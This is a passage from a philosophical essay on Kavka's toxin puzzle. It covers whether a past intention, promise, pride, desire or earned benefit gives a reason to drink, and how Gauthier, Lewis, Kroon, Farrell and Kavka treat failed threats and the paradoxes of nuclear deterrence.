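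Yudkowsky and Soares defend that way of thinking about refusal. When causal decision theorists say that taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor has done, they imagine the choice changing while an accurate prediction of it stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator gives a wrong answer while the laws of arithmetic stay the same. In their view, every decision theory relies on some way of imagining alternatives, so causal decision theorists can't assume that theirs is neutral.

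This reply is weaker for the toxin than for Newcomb's problem. If a perfect predictor expects you to leave the $1,000 and you take it, she has made a mistake. But if Kavka's scanner detects your intention to drink and you then refuse, it was still right, because you did intend to drink. The refusal is as strange as a broken calculator only if we also assume that you foresee your own reasoning perfectly. Few people do, although the threshold shows that much less foresight is enough to make drinking the better policy.

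Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the argument that their agents end up better off. They remark that it would be strange to hide decision theory textbooks from people you love in case they adopted the correct theory and did worse. But they claim this advantage only for what they informally call fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on how you behave and not on how you reach your decisions. The toxin puzzle isn't fair, because the billionaire pays for an intention. The myopic chooser and the causal decision theorist both refuse to drink, but the myopic chooser gets $1,000,000 because he sincerely intended to drink, while the causal decision theorist gets $0 because he didn't. The functional decision theorist ends up with $990,000, less than the myopic chooser.

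Yudkowsky and Soares could set the puzzle aside as unfair, but then they couldn't use their agent's $990,000 lead over the causal decision theorist as evidence for their theory. They would do better to limit their claim to people whose foresight is so good that they can intend to drink only if they will actually drink. For those people, the prize is in effect a reward for drinking, because none of them can get the money without getting ill.

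## Whether having decided gives you a reason to drink

Most people cannot foresee their own reasoning that well, so in the afternoon they face the simpler question of whether they have any reason to drink. You have the million, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. If anything counts in favour of drinking, it must be that you decided to drink last night, or that deciding made you rich.

Levy thinks there are only three ways to show that a person can win the money. The first is to show directly that she can form the intention, as Mele does with Ted. The second is to show that she is able to drink the toxin, and argue that she can intend whatever she is able to do. The third is to show that it would be rational for her to drink it, and argue that she can intend whatever it would be rational for her to do. Levy calls the third strategy the Rationalist Solution and thinks it is arguably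 the most popular among philosophers. It requires a reason to drink that outweighs the illness, so a good deal depends on whether having decided to drink gives her one.

### The bootstrapping objection

The simplest way to find a reason to drink would be to say that an intention is itself a reason to do what you intend. *Are Intentions Reasons?* (Broome 2001) rejects this. Suppose you have no reason for or against some act, and you decide to do it. If intentions were reasons, the balance would now favour the act, and you ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that merely deciding could create a reason out of nothing in this way. He calls this the bootstrapping objection, crediting Bratman, who had raised it earlier.

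Mistaken decisions make the problem clearer. In Broome's example, your reasons weigh slightly against visiting Paris, but you misjudge them and decide to go. You notice the mistake soon afterwards, before booking anything, and Broome thinks you should obviously change your mind. Suppose your reasons for going were worth $500 and your reasons against $520. If deciding to go added another $50 in favour of going, your mistaken decision would have made going the right choice.

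Smith (2015), in *One dogma of philosophy of action*, argues that philosophers accept this objection too readily. He agrees that you should change your mind about Paris, but says that someone who thinks intentions are reasons can explain this, because bad reasoning gives you a stronger reason to reopen the question. He also complains that the standard examples involve defective decisions, which can't show whether decisions normally give you reasons. In one of Bratman's examples, you decide to do something against your better judgement, and it would be odd if this strengthened the case for doing it. Smith also sees nothing magical in a state of mind giving you a reason, since loving someone can give you one.

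Piller (2013) argues in *The Bootstrapping Objection* that Broome's objection fails in all its versions. He points out that reasoning well from an unreasonable starting point doesn't make the conclusion reasonable. If you believe against the evidence that you are a better than average philosopher, you aren't entitled to expect your luck with journals to improve, even if that follows from your belief. Someone who holds that intentions are reasons could likewise say that foolish decisions give no support to the acts they lead to.

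These replies protect decisions that you reached by reasoning well about what to do, but not the decision to drink the toxin. Even if your reasoning at midnight was impeccable, it was about the profit from intending to drink and didn't strengthen the case for drinking.

A more cautious view is that intentions can only break ties. Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, attributes this view to T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang, and offers a new version of the bootstrapping objection that is meant to count against it too. Smith finds it plausible that if Portugal and Norway would make equally good holidays, having decided on Portugal makes it the place you should go. But the toxin puzzle has no tie to break, because refusing to drink is better by $10,000.

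To make drinking rational, your decision would have to give you a reason to drink worth more than $10,000. If every decision gave you a reason that strong, deciding on a whim to throw a $9,000 watch into the sea would make it rational to throw it. A defender could say that only some decisions carry so much weight, but she would have to explain what is special about them, and that special feature, rather than the mere fact of having decided, would give you the reason to drink.

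### Acting on the intention or dropping it

Someone who decides to do something and then simply fails to do it seems irrational, which is puzzling if intentions don't give us reasons. In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, Broome (2005) answers that rationality requires certain combinations of attitudes. Suppose the Queen intends to catch a plane at ten and believes she will catch it only if she intends to be up by six. She is irrational if she keeps this intention and this belief but doesn't intend to be up by six. She can fix this by forming that intention or by giving up her intention to catch the plane.

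In the 3:AM interview *Weighing goods and people, ethics out of economics, rationality through reasoning*, Broome compares intentions with contracts. A contract matters legally because the law requires you to fulfil it, and to pay compensation if you don't. Similarly, an intention matters because rationality requires you to intend the means necessary to carry it out, and not to have contradictory intentions.

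You might still try to get a reason to drink out of such a requirement:

1. You have a reason to see to it that, if you intend to drink, you drink.
2. You intend to drink.
3. So you have a reason to drink.

Broome denies that the conclusion follows. In his example, you have a good reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. You could avoid it by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself, but that gives you no reason to kill yourself. Similarly, you could satisfy the condition in step 1 by drinking the toxin or by ceasing to intend to drink it. Broome is also undecided whether we always have a reason to do what rationality requires, so he doesn't commit even to step 1.

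Broome holds that you must act on an intention unless you repudiate it, but that you can repudiate it without having a reason. You are irrational if you sit in front of the vial all afternoon, still intending to drink and never drinking, but not if you change your mind and pour the toxin away. So we can explain why it is irrational to keep an intention and not act on it, even if deciding to drink gave you no reason to drink.

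Someone who wants to defend drinking therefore has to appeal to something besides the bare decision, such as a promise, pride, a desire or the money.

### Promising yourself to drink

Perhaps in deciding to drink you also promised yourself that you would. Levy says that Gauthier never explicitly argues this, although Gauthier's talk of honouring assurances suggests it. Levy denies that such a promise would morally oblige you to drink, because you made it to get rich and nobody else's welfare or rights were at stake. He allows that a promise to yourself to become a better person might be different. He adds that we break promises to ourselves more easily than promises to others, and feel a different kind of guilt. Your past self wanted the money and got it, so you hurt nobody by abandoning the plan.

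Levy thinks you have at most a practical obligation based on your overall self-interest. But refusing serves your self-interest better, because it spares you a day of pain and you lose nothing by it. Someone who thinks that promises bind us whether or not keeping them does any good won't accept this comparison, since Levy treats the promise as a means to getting what you want.

She still has to deal with the fact that you can release yourself from a promise to yourself. If you promise a friend that you will drink the toxin, only your friend can release you, but if you promise yourself, you can release yourself in the afternoon, and you have a good reason to. The contract forbids the promise to your friend but not the one to yourself. Still, promising yourself won't help unless you take pride in never releasing yourself from such promises, and Kavka stipulates that you don't.

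### Pride in sticking to decisions

Someone who is proud of being steadfast may have a reason to drink even if she doesn't think of her decision as a promise. According to Rudy-Hiller, the philosopher J. Howard Sobel argued in 1994 that the value of steadfastness can make it rational to intend an act that was irrational before you formed the intention. *Book Review* (1995), in the journal *Ethics*, explains that Sobel's collection *Taking Chances*, which includes his essay *Useful Intentions*, explores the idea that rational acts maximise expected value. The satisfaction of sticking to a decision could count towards an act's expected value like anything else a person values.

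Suppose that Nora would pay $10,000 to avoid the discomfort of drinking the toxin and $12,000 to avoid going back on a decision. If she never decides to drink it, she has no reason to. But once she has decided, she should drink, because refusing would hurt her pride, and she minds that more than the discomfort. She can foresee this at midnight, so she can form the intention without expecting to act irrationally, and she wins the million.

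Nora's decision gives her a reason to drink because she already valued steadfastness and now has a decision to stick to. This isn't bootstrapping, since the decision doesn't create the reason by itself. Similarly, if you like your socks to match, putting on one red sock gives you a reason to put on the other.

Few people, unlike Nora, take pride in carrying out even pointless decisions. A runner who is proud of finishing a marathon with blisters on both feet may see nothing admirable in making herself ill for no purpose. If Nora valued sticking only to decisions that still had a point, she would have no reason to drink the toxin once she had been to the bank.

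You also could not easily acquire Nora's pride by midnight. Rudy-Hiller treats both steadfastness and masochism as outside Kavka's puzzle, which is about someone who will have no reason to drink. A masochist would have a reason because he enjoys suffering, and Nora would have one because she values keeping to her decisions.

### Coming to want to drink

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1998), a chapter that shares Kavka's title, Gilbert Harman asks whether you will have any reason to drink if the million depends on the intention alone. Levy lists Harman among the supporters of the Rationalist Solution. In *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, Shemmer (2005) names the chapter as a notable exception to the usual assumption that we can't directly and intentionally control our intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake).

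If we do have such control over our desires, you could decide at midnight to want to drink the toxin for its own sake, and this desire could give you a reason to drink it in the afternoon. MacIntosh also proposed a change of desires, but he expected a fully rational person's desires to change automatically, whereas here you would change them yourself.

People seem to make themselves want something when they play games. You may not care who wins at cards with your niece, but you make yourself care while you play because the game is no fun otherwise. But wanting to win at cards doesn't conflict with anything else you want, whereas you would have to want to drink the toxin more than you want to avoid a day of pain.

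Elijah Millgram argues that desiring at will is impossible in principle. Suppose you take a pill meant to give you a new desire, but afterwards you think it would be crazy to act on it. Millgram concludes that you don't really have the desire, because you would treat a real desire as bearing on what to do. Shemmer replies that this would show only that the pill hadn't worked. Sydney Shoemaker thinks the obstacle is merely empirical, and that if you could change your taste for broccoli at will, you could also change your desire to eat it. Shemmer finds the example misleading, since wanting broccoli because it tastes good is partly wanting it as a means to something else.

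Shemmer thinks nothing in the nature of desire rules out adopting one at will, but he also thinks our rational capacities limit how far we use any such ability. With the vial in front of you, you might well think it crazy to act on a desire you had adopted only for the money. You could presumably also drop such a desire at will, so it would have to be strong enough that you no longer wanted to be rid of it.

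Unlike pride, then, a new desire could help someone who starts the evening without it, but only if she has unusual control over what she wants. As with MacIntosh's proposal, Kavka's contract would allow this but Mele's version would not. Even under Kavka's terms, she would have won by giving herself a reason to drink.

### What the plan has already earned

A reason based on the money, by contrast, doesn't require an unusual character. Adopting the plan made you a million dollars, and perhaps this is a reason to carry it out by drinking the toxin. Levy calls such reasons backward-looking because they rest on something that has already happened. For example, having made a promise can be a reason to keep it, and having behaved badly can be a reason to accept blame.

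Levy thinks Gauthier needs what Levy calls the Rational Action Principle. Under this principle, if it is rational to intend an act in circumstances you expect, and those circumstances come about, then it is rational to perform the act, whatever you prefer by then. Normally an intention is rational because the intended act is, but in the toxin puzzle the principle would have to make drinking rational because intending to drink was.

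Gauthier defends drinking the toxin by judging the whole course of action, intending to drink and then drinking. Levy replies that if the course is rational partly because drinking is, Gauthier has assumed what he set out to prove. If drinking is rational because the course is, Gauthier still has to explain why we should judge only the course, and not the drinking itself, by its outcome.

Gauthier could answer that we often judge parts and wholes by different standards. For example, we judge a wall by whether it keeps out the wind, and a brick by what it contributes to the wall. But drinking the toxin contributes nothing to the course of action that made you rich. You had to expect to drink it to win the money, but it isn't obvious that you also had to drink it.

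Levy mentions sunk costs as another kind of backward-looking reason. Suppose you have an $80 theatre ticket that you can't return, and you wake up with a fever. Many people would still go to the play because they had paid, though it is controversial whether that is rational. The million is like a sunk cost, except that it is a gain you can't lose rather than a loss you can't recover. If the $80 is no reason to sit through the play with a fever, it is hard to see why the million would be a reason to make yourself ill.

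You might have a reason to drink if you owed it to the past self who earned you the money, but Levy quotes a 1997 passage in which Gauthier himself rejects this idea. Gauthier says that a rational person doesn't treat her relation to her past self as a relation to someone else, and that she gives no weight to concerns she no longer has.

If the past benefit were a good enough reason to drink, anyone could use it. You wouldn't need to have this reason at midnight, because you could foresee getting it along with the money. You also wouldn't need a side bet or a change of character. Of the four proposals, only this one would show that an ordinary person can win the money on Kavka's original terms.

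Suppose that Maya and Ruth both sincerely intend at midnight to drink the toxin the next afternoon. The scanner detects Maya's intention and she gets the million, but a power cut stops it from reading Ruth's, and she gets nothing. By the afternoon, neither has changed her mind. Surely Ruth should pour her toxin away. Gauthier would agree, because keeping her commitment would leave her $10,000 worse off than if she had never made it. So if Maya should drink, it must be because she has the million, not just because she decided to. But she will keep the million whether or not she drinks.

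An everyday example of the same kind would do much to settle whether Maya has a reason to drink. The person in it would already have received the whole benefit of her decision, nobody else would be relying on it, and she would have neither pride in sticking to it nor any wish to do what she decided. If she still seemed to have a reason to carry it out, we could believe that Maya has one too. Gauthier's harvest example doesn't meet these conditions, because your neighbour has worked in your fields and expects your help in return. A New Year's resolution doesn't either, since most of its benefits come from keeping it. Without a suitable example, the case for Maya's drinking rests on Gauthier's general claim that an act is rational if the way of deliberating that leads to it is rational.

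## Whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed

In 1984, Gauthier used a similar claim to defend nuclear retaliation. He argued that if it is rational to threaten an enemy with retaliation, it is also rational to retaliate when the threat fails. He withdrew this defence in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he also argued that it is rational to drink the toxin.

### How a threat differs from the toxin

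*Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986), a reply to Gauthier's original paper, describes a troublesome case in which two countries have nuclear weapons. The second would like to attack the first, as long as the first doesn't retaliate. The first wants above all to avoid an attack, but if attacked it would rather not retaliate, because that would make things worse for it. If the second country's leaders know this and think the first country's leaders are rational, they have no reason to take a threat of retaliation seriously.

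Suppose you lead the first country. An attack would cost you 100, in whatever units you like, and retaliating would cost you a further 50. If you make no threat, there is a 50% chance of an attack. If you sincerely intend to retaliate, and the enemy can tell, the chance falls to 5%. Your expected loss is then 0.05 × (100 + 50) = 7.5, compared with 0.5 × 100 = 50 without the threat. So the intention is well worth having, like the intention to drink the toxin. But the two cases look different when the time comes to act:

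| | You carry out the intention | You abandon it | You never had it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The toxin, once the million has arrived | $990,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The threat, once the enemy has attacked | −150 | −100 | −100 |

The last figure assumes that an enemy who attacked despite the threat would also have attacked without it. Drinking the toxin still leaves you $990,000 better off than if you had never intended to drink it, whereas retaliating leaves you 50 worse off than if you had never made the threat.

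Gauthier traces this to a difference between threats and assurances. When you have to decide whether to help your neighbour with her harvest, she has already helped you with yours, so your assurance has worked. But a threat works only if you never have to decide whether to carry it out, so by the time you are considering retaliation, you know that your plan has failed.

### Gauthier's defence of retaliation

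In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier defended retaliation anyway. With the numbers above, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is rational to adopt the policy with the lowest expected loss.
2. Sincerely intending to retaliate has an expected loss of 7.5, and making no threat has an expected loss of 50. So it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation.
3. If it is rational to adopt a policy, you cannot consistently reject the acts it requires.
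4. So if the enemy attacks, it is rational to retaliate.

Someone who accepts the linking principle would normally reason that because retaliating would be irrational, you cannot rationally intend it. Gauthier agreed that the intention and the act must match, but he argued that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate.

Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, takes him to support step 3 by appealing to a person's integrity over time. If you formed an intention rationally and nothing in you has changed since, it seems strange to call you irrational just for acting on it. Kroon replies that integrity can also be used to argue the other side, since someone who would normally have nothing to do with pointless destruction seems to compromise her integrity as soon as she forms the intention.

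On Gauthier's earlier view, you could drop an intention if your circumstances turned out quite different from what you had envisaged, or if you decided that you had formed it for bad reasons. Neither exception applies here, because you knew there was a 5% chance of an attack and you had good reason to make the threat.

The game theorists Brams and Kilgour object that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if precommitment guarantees that the threat will be carried out. If your missiles launched automatically, the enemy would have reason to fear them. But then you would have no decision to make after the attack, and *Gauthier on Deterrence* explicitly leaves such cases aside. The objection does show that the calculation assumes the enemy expects you to retaliate. If he can see that you would reconsider after an attack, the risk stays at 50% instead of falling to 5%, and the threat gains you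 nothing. Gauthier could reply that a rational person would not reconsider, but his argument was supposed to establish that.

### The lane

Gauthier changed his mind with the help of another farming example. A lane runs from the public road past your farm to your neighbour's. He maintains the stretch beyond your farm, which only he uses, and you have always shared the upkeep of the rest. Now he plans to stop contributing to the shared part, because you need it and will maintain it without him. You threaten to let it fall into disrepair if he does.

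Suppose the shared stretch of lane is worth $6,000 a year to each of you and costs $4,000 a year to maintain. If the threat works, you split the cost and are $4,000 better off than with no lane. If you had never made the threat, you would have maintained the lane alone and been $2,000 better off. But if the threat fails and you carry it out, you get nothing, which is worse than if you had never made it. So by the same test that makes it rational to drink the toxin, you should give in and repair the lane yourself. You can foresee this, so you can't sincerely make the threat.

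Unless you have misjudged the consequences, carrying out any single threat leaves you worse off than if you had never made it. This is because a threat, in Gauthier's sense, commits you to something that would be worse for you than putting up with what you are trying to prevent. Telling your neighbour that you won't help with her harvest unless she helps with yours is not a threat in this sense, since you would lose nothing by refusing to help her.

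Gauthier was tempted to go back to his old view because it lets you give the risky assurance about the harvest that his new test rules out. But the old view also commits you to carrying out threats that have failed.

Failed threats also illustrate why Gauthier gave up the old view. Suppose a threat has a 30% chance of saving you $1,000, and carrying it out if it fails would cost you $100. Making it is worth 0.3 × $1,000 − 0.7 × $100 = $230 on average, even though it will probably fail. You made the threat because you believed it was your best course of action, but when it fails, as you expected, you know that you would have done better to keep quiet. Gauthier says that carrying it out anyway would disregard this knowledge. In Your Fatal Threat, Parfit relies on the same change of belief.

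The younger Gauthier could reply that losing a good bet doesn't show that you were wrong to make it. If you stake $100 at the same odds and lose, knowing the result doesn't entitle you to your money back. But the bookmaker already has your $100, whereas you can still decide whether to carry out the failed threat, and the fact that making it was a good bet doesn't settle that decision.

### Policies and apocalyptic threats

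Gauthier didn't want to conclude that threats are never rational, so he considered threats that belong to a general policy. In his example, a firm has a policy of retaliating when competitors cut prices. A competitor has now cut its prices, and retaliating would cost the firm more than the firm would gain, even counting the effect on its reputation.

Suppose the policy has already deterred nine price cuts that would have cost the firm $1 million each. A tenth competitor cuts its prices anyway, and retaliating would cost the firm $2 million more than accepting the cut. If this were the firm's only threat, under Gauthier's test it should not retaliate. But the policy has saved the firm $9 million, so under the test it should retaliate, because it would still be $7 million better off than if it had never had the policy.

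This works only if the policy requires the firm to make threats as well as carry them out. Otherwise the firm could compare retaliating with never having made this particular threat, and the $9 million would be irrelevant.

The firm is now in much the same position as someone holding the vial. It has already saved the $9 million, and retaliating can only use up some of it. If you think the million is no reason to drink the toxin, you will probably think the $9 million is no reason to start a price war.

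Gauthier's answer also depends on which threats count as part of the same policy. Suppose the nine successes were all in the north and the failure is in the south. If the firm has one national policy, it should retaliate, but if it has a separate policy for each region, it should not. Gauthier could say that the number of policies depends on what the firm's managers intended when they adopted them. Still, it would be strange if whether they should start a price war depended on how they had grouped the regions.

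Carrying out a failed threat can fail Gauthier's test even when the threat is part of a general policy. If retaliating in the nuclear case would make you 800 worse off instead of 50, making the threat still looks slightly better in advance, because the expected loss is 0.05 × (100 + 800) = 45, which is less than 50. But if your general policy of making threats has saved you 200 over the years, carrying out this one after it failed would leave you 600 worse off than if you had never had the policy, so by Gauthier's test you should not retaliate.

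Gauthier calls a threat like this apocalyptic, because carrying it out would bring disaster on the person who made it. He concludes that "a rational agent cannot sincerely and wittingly issue an apocalyptic threat", however useful it might have been. A threat of all-out nuclear retaliation is presumably apocalyptic, so he seems to have given up the main case his 1984 argument was meant to defend. He also suspected that threats might never be rational among fully rational people, since the best policy may be to resist threats.

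### Whether the retreat affects the toxin

In 1984, Gauthier could have defended drinking the toxin with step 3 of his argument for retaliation: since it is rational to form the intention, it is rational to do what it requires. By 1994 he no longer accepted this step in general. He also required that carrying out the intention leave you better off than if you had never formed it. Drinking the toxin meets this condition, so he still held that drinking it is rational.

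But it is harder to see why this condition should matter so much. Gauthier says you need not retaliate because it would make your life go worse, but so would drinking the toxin, from that afternoon on. He can reply that the failed threat was a mistake and the intention to drink was not. That gives you a reason to regret the threat, but you cannot undo either decision. If your past commitment is a good enough reason to make yourself ill, a critic will ask why a commitment that has turned out badly is not a good enough reason to retaliate. And if you should consider only what you can still change, you should refuse both to drink and to retaliate.

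Gauthier's condition looks more natural when no risk is involved. If the illness were so bad that you would pay $1,100,000 to avoid it, you wouldn't want to become someone who drinks the toxin, so you would lose nothing by being unable to form the intention. The condition is a real disadvantage only when a commitment is worth making in advance but may turn out badly, which is true of all threats but not of the original toxin case. The 1994 retreat therefore doesn't refute the verdict on the toxin, but Gauthier can no longer defend that verdict by saying that rational intentions always lead to rational acts.

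### Lewis's separate judgments

David Lewis had rejected that principle from the start. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), he agrees with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He discusses both the rational and the moral versions of this claim and gives Gauthier the same answer on both.

Gauthier had said that someone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis replies that forming the intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are two different things, each with its own consequences, so you can approve of the first and condemn the second. Unfortunately, he says, forming the intention today may be right and still cause you to retaliate tomorrow, which would be wrong.

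On this view, you deliberate first about whether to acquire the intention and later about whether to retaliate, and neither deliberation settles the other. Like Parfit, Lewis therefore has to reject the linking principle. He speaks of "implanting" an intention in yourself, which sounds more like taking a pill than making a decision. A government might do something similar by putting vengeful people in charge of its missiles, but in the toxin puzzle you can't easily have someone else form the intention for you.

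Lewis also doubts that real nuclear deterrence fits the paradox, which requires you to know that retaliating would be useless. He imagines an American president after a large nuclear attack. The president would know there had been many explosions, but not exactly where or how powerful they were. He might not know the wind direction, how many people would survive, or how many missiles the enemy had left. A counterattack might be pointless, but it might also destroy those missiles or stop the war.

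This uncertainty can make retaliation worthwhile. Suppose you would lose 50 by retaliating, as before, but retaliation has a 30% chance of preventing a second attack in which you would lose 200. It then prevents an average loss of 0.3 × 200 = 60, which is more than the 50 you lose, so you have reason to retaliate even apart from your earlier threat. You don't need Gauthier's theory to justify retaliating, and you can rationally intend it in advance.

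Lewis therefore thinks that leaders should intend to counterattack only if, and only as far as, it would be right when the time came. He considers this an ample deterrent, because even a counterattack aimed only at the enemy's remaining missiles would do terrible damage, and the enemy couldn't be sure that it would stop there. Kavka and the philosopher Anthony Kenny suggested that a threat of useless, all-out retaliation must still be in the background to keep a limited war from getting worse. Lewis answers that nobody could recognise an all-out attack while it was happening, so a president would never knowingly face a choice between useless vengeance and doing nothing. He admits that the United States had plans for massive strikes, but says that planners produce many options that nobody intends to use.

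Lewis thinks any officers who did intend useless vengeance were wrong to form that intention, because it wasn't necessary for deterrence. Acting on it would also be wrong, so there would again be no paradox.

Kroon, however, thinks that governments did adopt a policy of massive retaliation, though perhaps inconsistently or only as a last resort. Lewis's argument also relies on his view that the weapons of 1984 could easily deter the Soviet Union. Even if Lewis is right about nuclear weapons, the problem remains for threats whose consequences are clear. You know what will happen to the lane if you stop repairing it, just as you know what the toxin will do to you.

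### Farrell and Kroon on who can make the threat

Kavka and Lewis both think it can be rational to form the intention to carry out a threat if it fails, but irrational to act on that intention. Kavka adds that a fully rational and morally good person could not form it. Daniel Farrell also thinks there must be something irrational about a person with such an intention, but according to Kroon, he finds Kavka's argument for this obscure and "much too facile".

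Farrell gives his own argument in *On Some Alleged Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1992), which Kroon discusses. If someone does something she knows to be irrational, we call her less than rational because she was willing to do it. Someone who merely intends to do it is also willing, even if she never gets the chance. Farrell also assumes that her commitment stays just as strong until the time comes, so if nothing else changes, she will go through with it. He concludes that we can't keep the two judgments apart as Lewis does, because the fault in the later act is already present in the person who intends it. Lewis told Kroon that he would clearly agree with this verdict on the person only if the standard for full rationality was very high.

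Kroon thinks a fully rational person can make the threat. He points out that being rational, like being fragile, is a disposition, and a glass can be fragile even if it wouldn't break in some very unusual conditions. Similarly, you are not irrational now just because you would be if you developed Alzheimer's disease. You can even deliberately use such a weakness. Kroon imagines a woman who would become psychotic if her enemies did a certain thing to her. They leave her alone because they fear what she would do, so she turns down a cure, which seems perfectly rational.

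But this woman only predicts her psychotic behaviour, while a person who makes a sincere threat has to intend to retaliate. Kroon agrees that she must imagine the attack and decide what to do about it on the basis of things she cares about now. This is a problem, because if she thinks about it calmly she will see that retaliating would only add to the misery. He suggests that she form the intention another way:

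1. She imagines an attack that comes in spite of everything she has done to show how much she wants to prevent it.
2. The thought makes her so angry that, in the imagined situation, she wants revenge more than she wants to do what is best.
3. In this frame of mind she decides to retaliate, although she knows that it would be irrational.
4. She gets the weapons she would need, and avoids setting up long reviews or delays that would make them hard to use.
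5. Her enemies see all this and realise that even a rational person might give in to such anger.

Her anger comes from her attachment to her country and its people, so unlike the woman in the psychosis example, she can recognise the person who retaliates as herself. Kroon therefore allows the two deliberations to have different outcomes. In the earlier one she responds to imagined anger, while in the later one, if she is still fully rational, she will respond to the reasons against retaliating.

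One objection is that people are braver in imagination than in real life. You may leave a violent film convinced that you would have fought back. Kroon accepts that this is a difficulty when the attack would be on somebody else, and thinks it made American threats to retaliate on behalf of Western Europe less credible. But he expects people to be better at predicting how they would react to the destruction of their own country.

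Another objection is close to Farrell's. Suppose two leaders form the same intention in the same way, and an enemy attacks only one of them. Kroon says that if she retaliates, she turns out to be less than fully rational, while the other leader remains fully rational. He compares this to moral luck, where how we judge someone depends partly on events outside her control. But if two drivers are equally drunk and only one hits a pedestrian, we can blame her for the injury and still say that both were equally reckless. Farrell can likewise say that the leader who wasn't attacked had the same fault and was lucky that nobody found out.

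It is also doubtful that Kroon's leader really intends to retaliate. Kroon says that even now she would prefer to act sensibly if the threat failed, and that she would refrain if she were truly rational at the time. She sounds more like someone who fears she might retaliate than someone who is settled on it. Kroon replies that even if her state of mind is not an intention, it may still be enough for a serious threat. Her enemies care about what she is likely to do, and they can fear her temper even if she doesn't intend to retaliate.

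This would not help you with the billionaire, whose scanner detects the intention itself. It is also hard to see what emotion you could use. Tomorrow afternoon, with the money in your account and the vial on the table, you would probably feel relieved that you don't have to drink it.

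## Whether it can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do

Nuclear retaliation would kill millions of people who had no part in the attack that provoked it. Gauthier and Lewis disagreed about whether retaliating could be rational. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka asked a moral question, whether it can be right to intend to retaliate if retaliating would be wrong. The moral and rational questions can have different answers. As Kavka later pointed out in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, a leader who wants revenge and cares nothing for foreigners may be rational to retaliate, but she still does wrong.

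### Special Deterrent Situations

Kavka imagines a superpower, nation N, whose leaders think only the threat of nuclear retaliation will reliably stop a rival from attacking. They are confident the threat will work if they mean it, but they fear that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. They also accept that they should not retaliate if a surprise attack destroyed their country. Retaliating would punish the rival's leaders and keep them from dominating the postwar world, but it would kill many millions of civilians, set back recovery everywhere and perhaps add enough fallout to wipe out humanity.

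Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. You are in one if you reasonably and correctly believe four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, you probably have to intend to harm innocent people if it occurs.
2. This intention would very probably prevent the offence.
3. The offence and the threatened response would both do very great harm, and the response would do about as much as the offence or less.
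4. If the offence occurred anyway, you would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

The third condition compares the two harms but ignores how likely they are. In his later book, Kavka instead required that the probabilities and harms together substantially favour having the intention. Suppose an attack would kill 50 million people and retaliation another 50 million. Without a threat, there is a 40% chance of an attack, so you can expect 0.4 × 50 = 20 million deaths. If you sincerely intend to retaliate, the chance of an attack falls to 2%, and even if you would certainly retaliate, you can expect only 0.02 × 100 = 2 million deaths.

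Kavka also needs to assume that you should do whatever has the best expected consequences when the stakes are high enough, even if other moral considerations count against it. He restricts this in three ways. A great harm must be at stake, so you may not treat people unjustly just to produce large benefits for others. People must be likely to suffer serious injustice if you don't act. And acting must carry at most a small risk that you will do something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing innocent people.

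The last restriction is for absolutists, who believe that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. An absolutist about killing civilians can still accept a small risk that she will one day do it. But Kavka recognises that he can't satisfy an absolutist who also forbids intending to kill them.

### The three paradoxes

The leaders of nation N would probably save millions of people from an unjust attack by forming the intention to retaliate, with only a small risk that they would ever retaliate. Under Kavka's assumption, it is right for them to form the intention. But under the fourth condition, it would be wrong to retaliate. So it can be right to intend to do something that you know would be wrong.

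The next paradox is that a rational and morally good leader can't form this intention:

1. She knows that she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.
2. Because she is good, she treats these as conclusive reasons for her not to do it.
3. Because she is rational, she does not intend to do what she thinks she has conclusive reasons not to do.
4. So she cannot intend to retaliate.

A vengeful leader would have no such difficulty. So some bad people can perform a right act that good people can't. Kavka describes the good person as "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". This difficulty is like yours at midnight, except that the good person's reasons against following through are moral, whereas you only want to avoid a day's illness.

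She might escape this problem by making herself morally worse. Strategists had suggested giving control of the weapons to a machine or to people known to be vengeful, and Kavka adds that a leader could give it to her own future self. She could enter a re-education programme that would teach her to care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka compares her to a lazy student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. If nothing else would prevent the attack, it would be right for her to try to corrupt herself. Parfit's drug raised the same issue about giving up rationality, whereas she would give up some of her goodness.

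Each paradox contradicts a principle that Kavka thinks most people accept:

| Paradox | Principle it contradicts |
|---|---|
| It can be right to form an intention to do what you know would be wrong. | Wrongful Intentions Principle: intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. |
| It can be right to do something that a rational and good person cannot do. | Right-Good Principle: an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in that situation. |
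| It can be right for a good person to try to corrupt herself. | Virtue Preservation Principle: it is wrong to deliberately lose or reduce your own virtue. |

Thomas Nagel had argued that the idea of justifiably sacrificing your moral integrity is incoherent, because if the sacrifice is justified, you keep your integrity by making it. Kavka replies that you can lose your virtue without doing anything wrong at the time. The leader does right when she enters the programme but becomes a worse person afterwards.

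The same reasoning applies to a leader who is already vengeful. If her vengefulness prevents an attack, it would be wrong for her to reform.

### One intention between two acts

Kavka traces the paradoxes to the fact that an intention is both the outcome of one act, forming it, and the beginning of another, carrying it out. We can judge it by either act. If a man decides to rob a bank, the two judgments agree, because he forms the intention in order to rob the bank. But a leader who intends to retaliate may have no desire to kill anyone. She wants the intention for its autonomous benefit, which is that the enemy doesn't attack, and if she gets that benefit, she never has occasion to retaliate. Her intention therefore looks good when we judge it by the act of forming it, which saves lives, and evil when we judge it by the retaliation, which would be a massacre.

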